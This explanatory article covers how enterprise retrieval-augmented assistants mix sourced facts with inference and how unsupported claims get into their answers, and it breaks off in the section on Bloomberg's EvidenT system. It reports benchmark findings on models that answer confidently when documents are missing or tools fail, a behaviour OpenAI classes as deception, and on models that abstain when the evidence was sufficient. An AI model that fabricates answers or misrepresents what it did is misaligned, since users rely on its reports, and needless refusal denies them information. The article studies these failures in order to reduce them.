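# Sourced facts and model inference in enterprise assistants: telling them apart and measuring unsupported claims

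## What an enterprise assistant does, and the kinds of statement it mixes

An enterprise assistant is a language-model system that uses an organisation's own documents and data to answer questions. Employees ask it about contracts, leave rules or past projects, and customers may use one in the help window on a company's website. The language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It writes the answer using facts that should come from the organisation's documents.

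An assistant's answer usually mixes several kinds of statement. One sentence may repeat a clause from a contract, while the next gives a total the model calculated from two clauses. Another may come from the model's training, and occasionally a sentence has no basis at all. They are all written in the same style, often with the same kind of reference numbers. Anyone who has to act on the answer or wants to measure how often the assistant is wrong needs to know which kind each sentence is.

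### From question to answer

A language model cannot answer from a company's files by itself, because they were not part of its training. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that once training ends, what the model has learned stays fixed in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The company could train the model further on its own documents, but this requires access to the parameters, costs more as the collection grows, and can damage abilities the model already had. Most builders therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document store and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question.

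A hypothetical firm rents its servers from a supplier under a hosting contract. An employee asks the assistant what the firm would need to do to leave the contract on 30 June.

Before anyone asks a question, the system converts contracts, spreadsheets and emails into plain text and cuts the text into short pieces, or chunks. Simpler systems cut after a fixed number of words, which is fast but can separate a rule from its exception. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends cutting at meaningful boundaries such as sentences or sections, with small overlaps, and storing headings, dates and authorship with the chunks. In the enterprise system described in *Structure and Diversity Aware Context Bubble Construction for Enterprise Retrieval Augmented Systems* (2026), a chunk is typically one spreadsheet row or one paragraph of a PDF, and each keeps a record of its document and its sheet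 or section. The assistant needs that record to cite the source later.

The system then indexes each chunk, commonly in two ways. A sparse index records the words themselves and suits exact matches, such as a contract number or a supplier's name. A dense index stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, so that a question about "leaving" can find a clause headed "termination". Tang and colleagues describe combining the two as a robust default, because they fail in different cases. The first search returns a broad set of candidates. A second step, reranking, moves the best ones to the top, and the system may then remove duplicates and trim what is left.

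For the hosting question, four passages survive:

- Source 1, a contract clause, requires 90 days' written notice.
- Source 2, another clause, sets a leaving fee of 20% of the charges for the months remaining in the contract year.
- Source 3, the price schedule, gives an annual charge of €240,000 and a contract year that runs from January to December.
- Source 4 is an email from the supplier's account manager, according to which the supplier is keen to keep the firm's business.

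Next the system assembles a prompt, the full text that the model receives. *MM-BizRAG* (2026) describes a question-answering system for businesses that numbers the chunks, prints each number at the start and end of its chunk, adds any instructions from the user, and finally instructs the model to include citations throughout its answer. The system uses simple numbers because a model is more likely to make mistakes when copying a long document identifier. In this design the model writes the citations itself, by the same word-by-word prediction that produces the rest of the answer, and no separate mechanism looks up where a sentence came from.

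Newer assistants use what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, a loop in which the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Some systems first ask the model whether it already has the answer, and search only if it does not. But according to the survey, models judge the limits of their own knowledge poorly. Some answers from a RAG product may therefore not rest on a retrieved document.

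### Parametric memory

The term RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model of 400 million parameters to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They called the index, which people can inspect and replace, the non-parametric memory. They called the model's parameters the parametric memory, which holds what the model learned in training and can repeat without any document.

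Both memories bear on every word. In simplified notation, the model calculates for each candidate next word the probability

p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ ; θ)

where x is the question, z the retrieved text, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ the words written so far, and θ the parameters. The calculation yields one probability per candidate word. It keeps no account of how much z and θ each contributed, so nothing in the finished text shows which words came from where.

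Lewis and colleagues observed a system using both a retrieved document and parametric memory within a single book title. The system was writing quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway, and because it scored the retrieved passages separately, they could see how heavily it relied on each one at each word. When it produced "Sun", the weight was on the passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*. For the rest of the title, the weight spread evenly across the passages, as though no particular passage mattered any more. They then gave "The Sun" to the same kind of language model without any documents, and it completed the title, which showed that parametric memory could supply the rest once a document had supplied the start.

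Lewis and colleagues also looked at questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. The system still got 11.8% of them right, where a system that can only copy from its passages would score zero. Some of these answers may have come from clues in the passages rather than from the model's memory, and the model is tiny by current standards. Still, the result shows that an answer can be correct without appearing in the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues presented this as an advantage, which it is for a quiz, but it may not be for a firm asking about its own contract.

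Most present-day assistants give even less evidence of a claim's provenance (whether it came from a given passage or the model's memory) than that 2020 system did. They usually place all the passages in one prompt, which loses the separate weight the earlier design gave each passage. Some designs mix source text with other text before the assistant writes its answer. Tang and colleagues describe indexes that store summaries of clustered documents alongside the originals, and a medical system that generates background documents to fill gaps in what it retrieved, then selects evidence from both sets. In a system like the medical one, a "passage" may itself have come from the model's memory.

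### Support by the source and truth in the world

Faulty output is usually called hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the term, at its most inclusive, as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is one that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. In the survey's example, a model summarizing an article on COVID-19 vaccines added that China had already started clinical trials.

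The added sentence about China might well be true. Ji and colleagues note that an extrinsic hallucination can come from correct outside knowledge and can even make a text more useful. They therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is consistency with the source provided, from factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. Some of the researchers they survey, however, measure factuality against the source, which makes the two words mean the same thing. In question answering, they found no standard definition, and much of the work took world knowledge as the source. A "hallucination rate" for an assistant is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which property it measures.

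For an enterprise assistant, support is a more practical notion than truth, because checking support requires only the answer and the passages, whereas checking truth may require a phone call to a supplier. A claim here is one statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. A passage supports a claim when it gives enough reason to accept it; many papers call this groundedness or faithfulness. A supported claim can still be false. For example, if the hosting supplier raised its price last month in a letter that nobody filed, the claim that the annual charge is €240,000 would be fully supported but false. A remark about how long such moves usually take can also be true even if nothing in the files supports it.

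The division into intrinsic and extrinsic is too coarse for business answers, though. "Extrinsic" covers sound general knowledge, a hopeful reading of an email and a fabrication, which a company would want to treat differently. The division also doesn't distinguish a claim that repeats a clause from one that has to be calculated from two clauses.

### Five kinds of claim

The assistant's answer to the hosting question makes eight claims. The firm sees them as a paragraph of ordinary prose, without the last column.

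| Claim in the answer | Source cited | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The contract requires 90 days' written notice. | 1 | Stated |
| The leaving fee is 20% of the charges for the months remaining in the contract year. | 2 | Stated |
| The annual charge is €240,000. | 3 | Stated |
| Leaving on 30 June would cost €24,000. | 2 and 3 | Derived |
| The firm must give notice by 1 April. | 1 | Derived |
| A move of this sort usually takes several weeks. | none | Outside |
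| The supplier will probably waive the fee. | 4 | Overdrawn |
| The supplier waived the fee in 2023. | 3 | Invented |

A **stated claim** is one that a source passage makes in the same or equivalent words. A reader can check it by comparing it with the passage.

A **derived claim** appears in no passage but follows from the passages by calculation or sound reasoning. An annual charge of €240,000, spread evenly, is €20,000 a month. The six months remaining after 30 June come to €120,000, and 20% of that is €24,000. Counting back 90 days from 30 June gives a notice date of 1 April. Both claims are correct, but searching the contract for "24,000" or "1 April" would find nothing. They are also the most useful part of the answer, because the firm asked what leaving would take and they give it a sum and a deadline.

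An **overdrawn claim** is a conclusion presented as following from the passages when it does not. The account manager's email is real, and the supplier is keen to keep the business, but that gives it a reason to enforce the leaving fee as well as a reason to be generous about it. The prediction that the supplier will waive the fee is therefore overdrawn, even if it turns out to be correct, because it does not follow from the email.

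An **outside claim** is true but comes from the model's training rather than the passages. An example is the statement that such moves usually take several weeks, assuming that is true. The claim is useful because a firm that must leave by 30 June should plan for that time. However, it describes such moves in general and gives no information about this firm's servers.

An **invented claim** has no basis in the passages or in the world. Source 3 is a price schedule and contains nothing about 2023 or a waiver. A reader who believes the supplier waived the fee once will more readily believe it will do so again, and may leave €24,000 out of the budget.

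Two of these distinctions are hard to draw. Derived and overdrawn claims both come from inference and differ only in the quality of the reasoning, so separating them takes judgement. Outside and invented claims differ in whether they are true, which a reader cannot determine from the four sources alone. Those sources do not show that the claim about several weeks is true or that the claim about 2023 is false. The citations may even mislead the reader, since seven of the eight claims have one, including the invented claim, and the only claim without one is true.

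### Two cases: Air Canada and KPMG

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's policy page, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund.

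The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

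The sum is small, and the ruling is not evidence about language models in particular, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The ruling matters here because the chatbot's reply linked to a source that contradicted it, and the link did not excuse the company.

In the other case, the consulting firm KPMG published a report in October 2025 on how companies use AI agents, with footnoted case studies from many countries. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that several of these were false (*KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*). The bank UBS called the assertions about it "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed the claims about them. KPMG wrote that NHS Greater Manchester uses AI agents to triage patients and predict readmissions, but the press release cited in the footnote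 is about a lung cancer tool and doesn't mention agents doing such work. KPMG took the report off its websites while it investigated. Its spokesman said the firm's guidelines already required staff to validate content and verify sources.

GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, had found the errors. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, it blames an AI referencing tool because the same odd mistakes (reworded titles, and topics in place of author names) recur throughout the list. GPTZero inferred this cause from a pattern, and it has a product to sell. The false claims are better established, since the Financial Times verified the inaccuracies and contacted the organisations concerned.

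GPTZero's reviewers asked two questions about the report's 45 citations. The first was whether the citation accurately identifies a real source. Only five do. Another 28 loosely match a real source but have reworded titles or wrong details, and 12 are too vague to trace. The second was whether the source supports the claim. Of the 33 citations that the reviewers could match to a source, they judged that 12 support the claim, seven support it in part and 14 do not support it. These counts are rough because the reviewers did not check every claim exhaustively. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supports its claim, while 11 of the 28 with faulty details lead to a source that does. The footnote for UBS, one of the accurate five, correctly names a real magazine article, but the article does not describe the AI agents that KPMG attributed to the bank, so a reader who checked only that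 the article existed would have missed the error.

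## How unsupported statements get into an answer

An unsupported claim can enter an answer at any step from searching the documents to writing the final sentence, and the repair depends on where it entered. For example, an assistant might state the wrong leaving fee because the search never found the price schedule, or because the model misread the schedule in its prompt. A better model would not fix the first problem, and a better search would not fix the second. The answer rarely shows which of the two happened, but a record of what the system retrieved often does.

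### When the search misses the passage

Suppose the search for the hosting question returns the two contract clauses and the email but not the price schedule. The model has the 20% fee rate but not the annual charge it applies to. It should state the rule and add that the sources do not contain the annual charge. It may instead supply a plausible charge and calculate a fee from it.

One way to measure how much error comes from the search is to give the model the correct page and see how much its answers improve. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) did this at Microsoft in *AgenticRAG*, using FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings. Their store held 84 documents of about 140 pages each. A conventional RAG system answered 24% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5-mini answered 94% when given the correct page directly, so most of the errors came from the search. The split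 is approximate because *AgenticRAG* lists no model beside the 24% score, and a weaker model may account for some of the errors.

They then let GPT-5-mini do its own searching. It could rephrase its query, look for keywords inside a document and open a long file at a chosen line. It reached 92% without anyone supplying the page, but used about 115,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search.

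*Meet the researcher fighting AI hallucinations at Google Cloud* (Morange, 2026) describes the same weakness. Research scientist Cyrus Rashtchian and his colleagues consider a question that needs three documents from two databases. A system that searches once finds one piece, and the model guesses the rest. Google has a commercial interest in this account because it sells a repeated-search product as the remedy, but the Microsoft figures are consistent with it.

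A claim of this kind is recognisable because it contains a specific number, date or name that appears in none of the retrieved passages and cannot be calculated from them. A person can then check the document store by hand to find out whether the search missed a passage containing that detail or the company's files lack it.

### Sufficient context

A search can also return passages that are on topic but do not contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question Q and a set of passages C as having sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C. A system can judge sufficiency before the model writes anything, because it needs only the question and the passages, whereas judging support requires a claim to check.

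Passages do not meet the definition if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A reader may combine facts from them but may not invent a connection. For example, a passage that gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother does not establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if other passages identify his mother as Alice and state that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if another passage describes Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille.

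To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and passages. They chose hard pairs, in which the passages often mention the right person or place without answering the question. They then gave the definition and one worked example to a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They instructed the model to list the smaller questions that had to be settled, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, then answer them, and only then give a yes-or-no label. Its labels matched the human ones in 93% of cases. Checking whether the known correct answer appears in the passages matched the human labels in 81%, but this method can't be used in a live assistant because the correct answer isn't known in advance.

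The labels allowed them to separate two kinds of wrong answer. On a set with human labels, the results were as follows.

| Model | Sufficient context: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient context: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
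| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% / 4.8% / 17.5% | 7.7% / 73.1% / 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

When the passages did not contain enough information, the models gave wrong answers 15% to 40% of the time instead of abstaining. The percentages are consistent with 63 questions with sufficient context and 52 without, so one question changes a score by about two points and the ranking of the models means little. The models did worse on larger public test sets, where Gemini supplied the labels. Given insufficient context, they tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially if the question required several facts.

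Retrieval also made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because many questions became answerable. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any text at all raises a model's confidence, which would make retrieving bad passages more dangerous than retrieving none.

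Lewis and colleagues observed that a model can answer correctly when no passage contains the answer, and the larger test sets also confirmed this. The leading models answered correctly on 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. For others, the model took part of the answer from the passages and the rest from parametric memory, or could have answered without any passages. A test that scores only correctness counts all of these answers as successes.

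Developers have since replaced all five models, and results from later tests are mixed. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which included Claude Sonnet 4 and the large Chinese model Qwen3-235B, found that many models still filled gaps in the evidence with content that fitted the context but had no basis in it. It also found that models sometimes abstained when the evidence was sufficient. Claude Sonnet 4 did this most often, at 26%, compared with 12% for Qwen3-235B. Results also depend heavily on the task. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), which removed the correct option from clinical multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" only 38% of the time, although that option was on the list.

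A yes-or-no label is also too coarse for many business questions. Without the price schedule, the hosting passages support an answer about the notice period but not the fee, so the right answer states the notice period and abstains on the fee. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on questions like this, where they should answer some parts and abstain on others. It notes that earlier tests gave the whole answer a single score.

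### Old, conflicting and wrongly joined passages

Sufficient context does not guarantee a true answer. Joren and colleagues count passages as sufficient even if the answer they contain is wrong, because the correct answer isn't available in advance in a live system. Suppose an amendment last year cut the hosting contract's notice period from 90 days to 60, and the search returns only the original clause. The context is sufficient and supports the assistant's answer of 90 days, but that answer is false.

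Instructing a model to abstain does little when the retrieved passages are misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models under matched conditions with five passages per question. In one condition, the passages lacked the answer. In another, the researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. The models had to choose explicitly between answering and abstaining. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, telling them to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Larger models might do better on general knowledge, where their memory can contradict the passage. For a private contract, however, no model can tell from the old clause alone that a newer one exists. The assistant has to store the document's date or version with the chunk and compare it with the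 rest of the collection.

If the search returns both the clause and the amendment, the conflict is at least visible, but the context is insufficient unless something shows which text prevails, such as a date or a sentence replacing the old clause. A model may still give one figure and leave out the other. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports Zhang and Wu's finding, from their five-level Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026), that models answer too readily when the evidence conflicts. A reviewer can detect this by listing every value the passages give for the same item and checking whether the answer mentions more than one.

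Errors that combine details from different sources are harder to catch. Suppose the firm also has a backup contract with the same supplier that requires 30 days' notice and has no leaving fee. Both contracts have a clause headed "Termination", and the two clauses may look alike after chunking. If the assistant answers that the firm must give 30 days' notice and pay a 20% fee, its answer matches neither contract, but a search for either figure will find a real clause. To detect the error, a reviewer has to check that all parts of the claim come from passages about the same contract, party and period. Better retrieval would not remove all such errors, because Joren and colleagues also found cases where the model combined facts wrongly even though the passages contained all the necessary information.

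### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why models readily fill gaps. They discuss how models come to make false statements and why later training doesn't stop them from doing so.

The first part concerns pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that any model of language can also serve as such a judge, and that its errors in the two tasks are linked:

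err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes a plausible falsehood, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is its error rate when classifying statements as valid or false, given an equal mix of both. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small after pretraining. The two subtracted terms are small for facts such as birthdays, where each right date has 364 wrong ones. If a model cannot tell the right date from the others, it will often write a wrong one.

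The difficulty is greatest for arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. This extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A company's annual hosting charge is also an arbitrary fact, and it usually won't appear in the training text at all. Retrieval has to supply it, and when retrieval fails, any figure the model gives is a guess.

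None of this makes false statements inevitable, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would make none. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored keeps developers from ending up with a model closer to that. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer lost c points, guessing would earn p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Abstaining would then be better below 50% confidence with a one-point penalty, and below 75% with a three-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising abstention, because they argue that a few extra tests for hallucination cannot outweigh all the others.

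A ranking by accuracy alone would put OpenAI's o4-mini ahead of its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gave far more wrong answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. The newer model was wrong less often because it abstained on 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for the older model, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*.

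The argument is more persuasive about the direction of the pressure than about its strength. Developers compete on much the same leaderboards, yet their models differ widely, so public scoring evidently leaves developers a good deal of choice. AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it does not get right. In the spring of 2026 the figure was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*.

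Teaching a model to abstain is also difficult. Joren and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 questions with their correct answers, and it stopped abstaining altogether, which fits the theory. When they replaced a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know", the model abstained on about 2% of questions in the Musique test set, still below the 12% of the untrained version. Rewarding abstention can also make an assistant withhold information it has been given, such as a notice period printed in the contract. The *LIT-RAGBench* figures for Claude Sonnet 4 suggest this kind of failure.

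### When the file never arrived

Guessing is most striking when the model has no document to read. For example, an employee may attach a hosting contract and ask for a summary, but the file is a scan with no machine-readable text, or the upload fails without an error message. The prompt then contains the request and perhaps the file name, but not the text of the contract. Because hosting contracts resemble one another, the model can still write a credible summary.

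OpenAI tests for this by deleting all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and counting how often the model still attempts an answer. OpenAI classes such answers as deception, meaning that the response misrepresents what the model did, whether or not there was anything like intent. A related test gives the model a question that requires web browsing and makes the browsing tool return errors. The figures below come from the GPT-5 system card, the document in which OpenAI reports its tests of the model, and from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

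| Model | Answered with the image missing | Deceptive when browsing failed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 89% with strict output rules, 54% with lenient ones | 9.1% |

The fall from o3 to GPT-5 supports the argument about incentives. During training, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks with missing inputs or broken tools and rewarded it for saying that it could not complete them. The later rise shows how easily the improvement can disappear. OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts with strict output requirements, such as an instruction to output only an integer. When GPT-5.2 could not both follow the format and abstain, it followed the format. Strict requirements do not explain the whole rise, since the rate was still 54% with lenient requirements, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1. The first two rows come from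 a different system card, which does not distinguish strict from lenient requirements, so small differences between the rows are not very meaningful.

The conflict over format matters to businesses because they often ask for output that another program can read. A form that requires a fee in euros for every contract and doesn't allow "not found" as an entry recreates the conditions under which GPT-5.2 did worst.

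Later models have improved in some respects and not in others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations the model was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates a rise in fabricated facts over GPT-5.4, although OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations produced false alarms. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a task requires an unavailable search tool. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge that the tool was missing ten times as often as Astra. This is a large improvement, but the test is simple and does not involve a missing document.

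To detect a missing file reliably, the system should record how many characters it extracted from the file and how many reached the prompt. An answer that would fit almost any document of its type also suggests a missing file. For example, a summary of the hosting contract might mention notice, fees and liability without a clause number or an amount. But the text is a poor guide, because a model can invent clause numbers and amounts too.

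### Conclusions that need an extra premise

A model can also have all the right passages, copy every fact correctly and still reach an unsupported conclusion. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this logic-based hallucination. The content may even be factually correct, but the inference that produced it is unreliable. The overdrawn claim in the hosting answer is of this kind, and its weakness appears when the steps are written out:

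1. The supplier is keen to keep the firm's business. (Source 4)
2. A supplier that is keen to keep a customer will probably waive its leaving fee. (No source)
3. The supplier will probably waive the fee.

The conclusion depends on the second step, which the answer never stated. Multi-step answers usually acquire unsupported premises this way. The model uses a generalisation from its training to connect passages about one thing (here, the supplier's wishes) to a conclusion about another (the fee). A reader can expose the gap by asking whether someone could accept every passage and still reject the conclusion without contradiction, as someone could in this case.

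Sound derivations may also contain unstated premises. The €24,000 fee depends on the annual charge being spread evenly across the months, and the 1 April notice date depends on the notice period being counted in calendar days. Most readers would accept both assumptions, but another clause in the contract could contradict either one. If the answer stated them, the firm could check them. The risk grows with each step because each result becomes a premise for the next. If the model then used the expected waiver to calculate next year's savings, the result would look like plain arithmetic, and the reader would have to trace it back two steps to find the assumption.

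### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, before they answer. These steps could reveal that a premise is missing or introduce an unsupported one, and there is experimental evidence for both.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined reasoning traces from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. At low reasoning effort, the model considered a few possible answers to a factual question and then abstained. With more reasoning, it moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, without any new evidence. Wrong answers appeared earlier in the longer traces and recurred more often, frequently with fabricated details that supported the tentative answer but came from no document.

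Other studies also link longer reasoning to more errors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that found that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models on factual tests, and that hallucination increases with the length of the reasoning chain. *MM-THEBench* (2026), which uses questions about images, found that longer chains were associated with more reasoning errors in large open models, though Claude Opus 4.1 controlled them better. These are correlations, and a hard question may cause both the longer reasoning and the error.

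*PhantomBench* (2026) confirmed that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models but found that giving them a larger reasoning budget did not increase the rate. One model it tested, gpt-oss-20b, hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. That comparison is imperfect because the model often exceeded the length limit at medium and high effort. Still, the results suggest that reasoning models' higher rate comes more from how developers trained them than from how long they reason. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from Yao and colleagues, who found that training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. In tests on typical ChatGPT questions with browsing, the share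 of claims containing an error was 65% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3, which is also a reasoning model.

Much of this evidence comes from questions that models answer from memory, and none of these experiments directly counts the premises that a model adds to a set of company documents. This could matter because a model working from memory can only reason further over the same uncertain recollection. A model with access to the documents can reread a clause or search for a missing one, as GPT-5-mini did on FinanceBench. More steps are therefore likely to help when they bring in evidence, but there is little reason to expect the same from steps that only extend an argument. A builder can test this by running the same questions at two effort settings and comparing the claims that no passage supports.

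### Tracing a claim back to its cause

When a reviewer finds an unsupported claim, three checks in a fixed order will usually locate the fault.

1. **Log what was retrieved.** The log needs the searches, the passages with their dates and versions, the amount of text extracted from each file, and the final prompt. The prompt matters because the system may find the right passage and then trim it to save space. If a file contributed no text, the diagnosis can stop here.

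2. **Check whether the passages suffice.** The reviewer takes each part of the question separately and judges it without looking at the answer, which could make thin evidence seem adequate. If something is missing, a manual search of the store separates a failed search from a gap in the files. Conflicting passages and superseded versions also come to light at this step. A model can do the labelling in bulk, but even the 93% accuracy that Joren and colleagues reached means about seven mistakes in every hundred, so people should check a sample.

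3. **Check the generation.** If the passages suffice, the fault lies in how the model used them. The reviewer reruns the question with only the necessary passages. If the error disappears, the other passages probably distracted the model or supplied a detail that it joined wrongly. If it remains, the reviewer writes out the steps and looks for a premise without a source. A further run with no passages at all shows whether the model can produce the claim from memory. Because answers vary from run to run, each comparison needs several attempts. The citation is weak evidence at this stage, since a model can attach one to a claim it has already written.

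An unsupported statement is still a model error when the retrieved passages are insufficient. If the price schedule was missing from the passages and the answer gave a fee anyway, the search failed to find the schedule and the model failed to abstain. Fixing only the search would correct this answer, but the model could still invent a figure the next time a document was missing.

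## Building an assistant that separates sources from inference

Tracing a fault helps a builder repair the system, but the employee reading the answer still has to decide which sentences to rely on. The builder therefore needs a policy for statements that go beyond the documents. One policy is to forbid inference, so the assistant shows only what the documents contain. Another is to allow inference but label it. A third is to let the assistant write unmarked prose and check it later for claims that the sources do not support.

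If each policy worked perfectly, the eight claims in the hosting answer would fare as follows.

| Claim | Forbid inference | Label inference | Leave unmarked, check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice; 20% fee; €240,000 a year | Appear as quotations | Appear as "stated", with the passage | Appear as plain prose |
| Fee of €24,000; notice by 1 April | Do not appear | Appear as "calculated", with the inputs | Appear, with no sign that they are calculations |
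| A move usually takes several weeks | Does not appear | Appears as general knowledge | Depends on how strict the check is |
| The supplier will probably waive the fee | Does not appear | Appears as a judgement, with its premise | Does not appear |
| The supplier waived the fee in 2023 | Does not appear | Does not appear, since no honest label fits it | Does not appear |

In practice each policy falls short of its column, and there is much better evidence on some of the shortfalls than on others.

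### Forbidding inference

A ban on inference makes the most sense where the exact wording matters and the company must honor it, as with the refund rules that Air Canada's chatbot got wrong. It is also the easiest policy to enforce, because a simple program can test whether a passage is a copy but not whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, has built a system close to this policy. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how it grew out of a month-long pilot of a conventional RAG assistant. In the pilot, 55 users in roles such as operations, legal and support asked about 4,000 questions. The prompt already told the model to answer only from the documents, to cite their web addresses, and to reply that it had insufficient information if the documents lacked the answer. Users still ran into three faults. Some cited addresses did not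 belong to any retrieved document. Others led to a real document that did not contain the cited content, which Kabra and colleagues call citation drift. And some led to the right document, but it was so long or badly structured that the user could not find the relevant lines.

EvidenT, the system that followed, puts a mechanical test between the search and the answer:

1. The system sends the question to each of the company's document stores, such as wikis and policy manuals, and pools the top results.
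2. A first model call copies out the relevant passages character for character, and gives the address of the document each one came from. It does not answer the question.
3. Ordinary code compares each passage with the document at that address, and then keeps, repairs or deletes the passage.
4. A second model call writes the answer from the surviving passages alone, with a citation after each sentence.
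5. A final program tidies the formatting. When the user clicks on a citation, the interface opens the document and highlights the passage.

The comparison in step 3 uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For a passage p and its cited document d, the overlap is

overlapₙ(p, d) = |Gₙ(p) ∩ Gₙ(d)| / |Gₙ(p)|

where Gₙ(p) is the collection of all n-grams in the passage, counting repeats. Bloomberg uses n = 5, so the score is the share of the passage's five-word runs that also occur in the document. Above a threshold of 0.7, the system keeps the whole passage. Between 0 and 0.7, it cuts the passage down to the part that matches. At exactly 0, it suspects a wrong address and looks through the other retrieved documents for one that scores above 0.7. If it finds one, it corrects the address, and if not, it deletes the passage.

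Suppose the notice clause in the hosting contract reads "Either party may end this contract by giving 90 days' written notice", and the model copies 60 instead of 90. The twelve words contain eight five-word runs, and the four that include the number don't match the source, so the overlap is 0.5. The system trims the passage to "Either party may end this contract by giving", which removes the wrong number but leaves the firm without its notice period.

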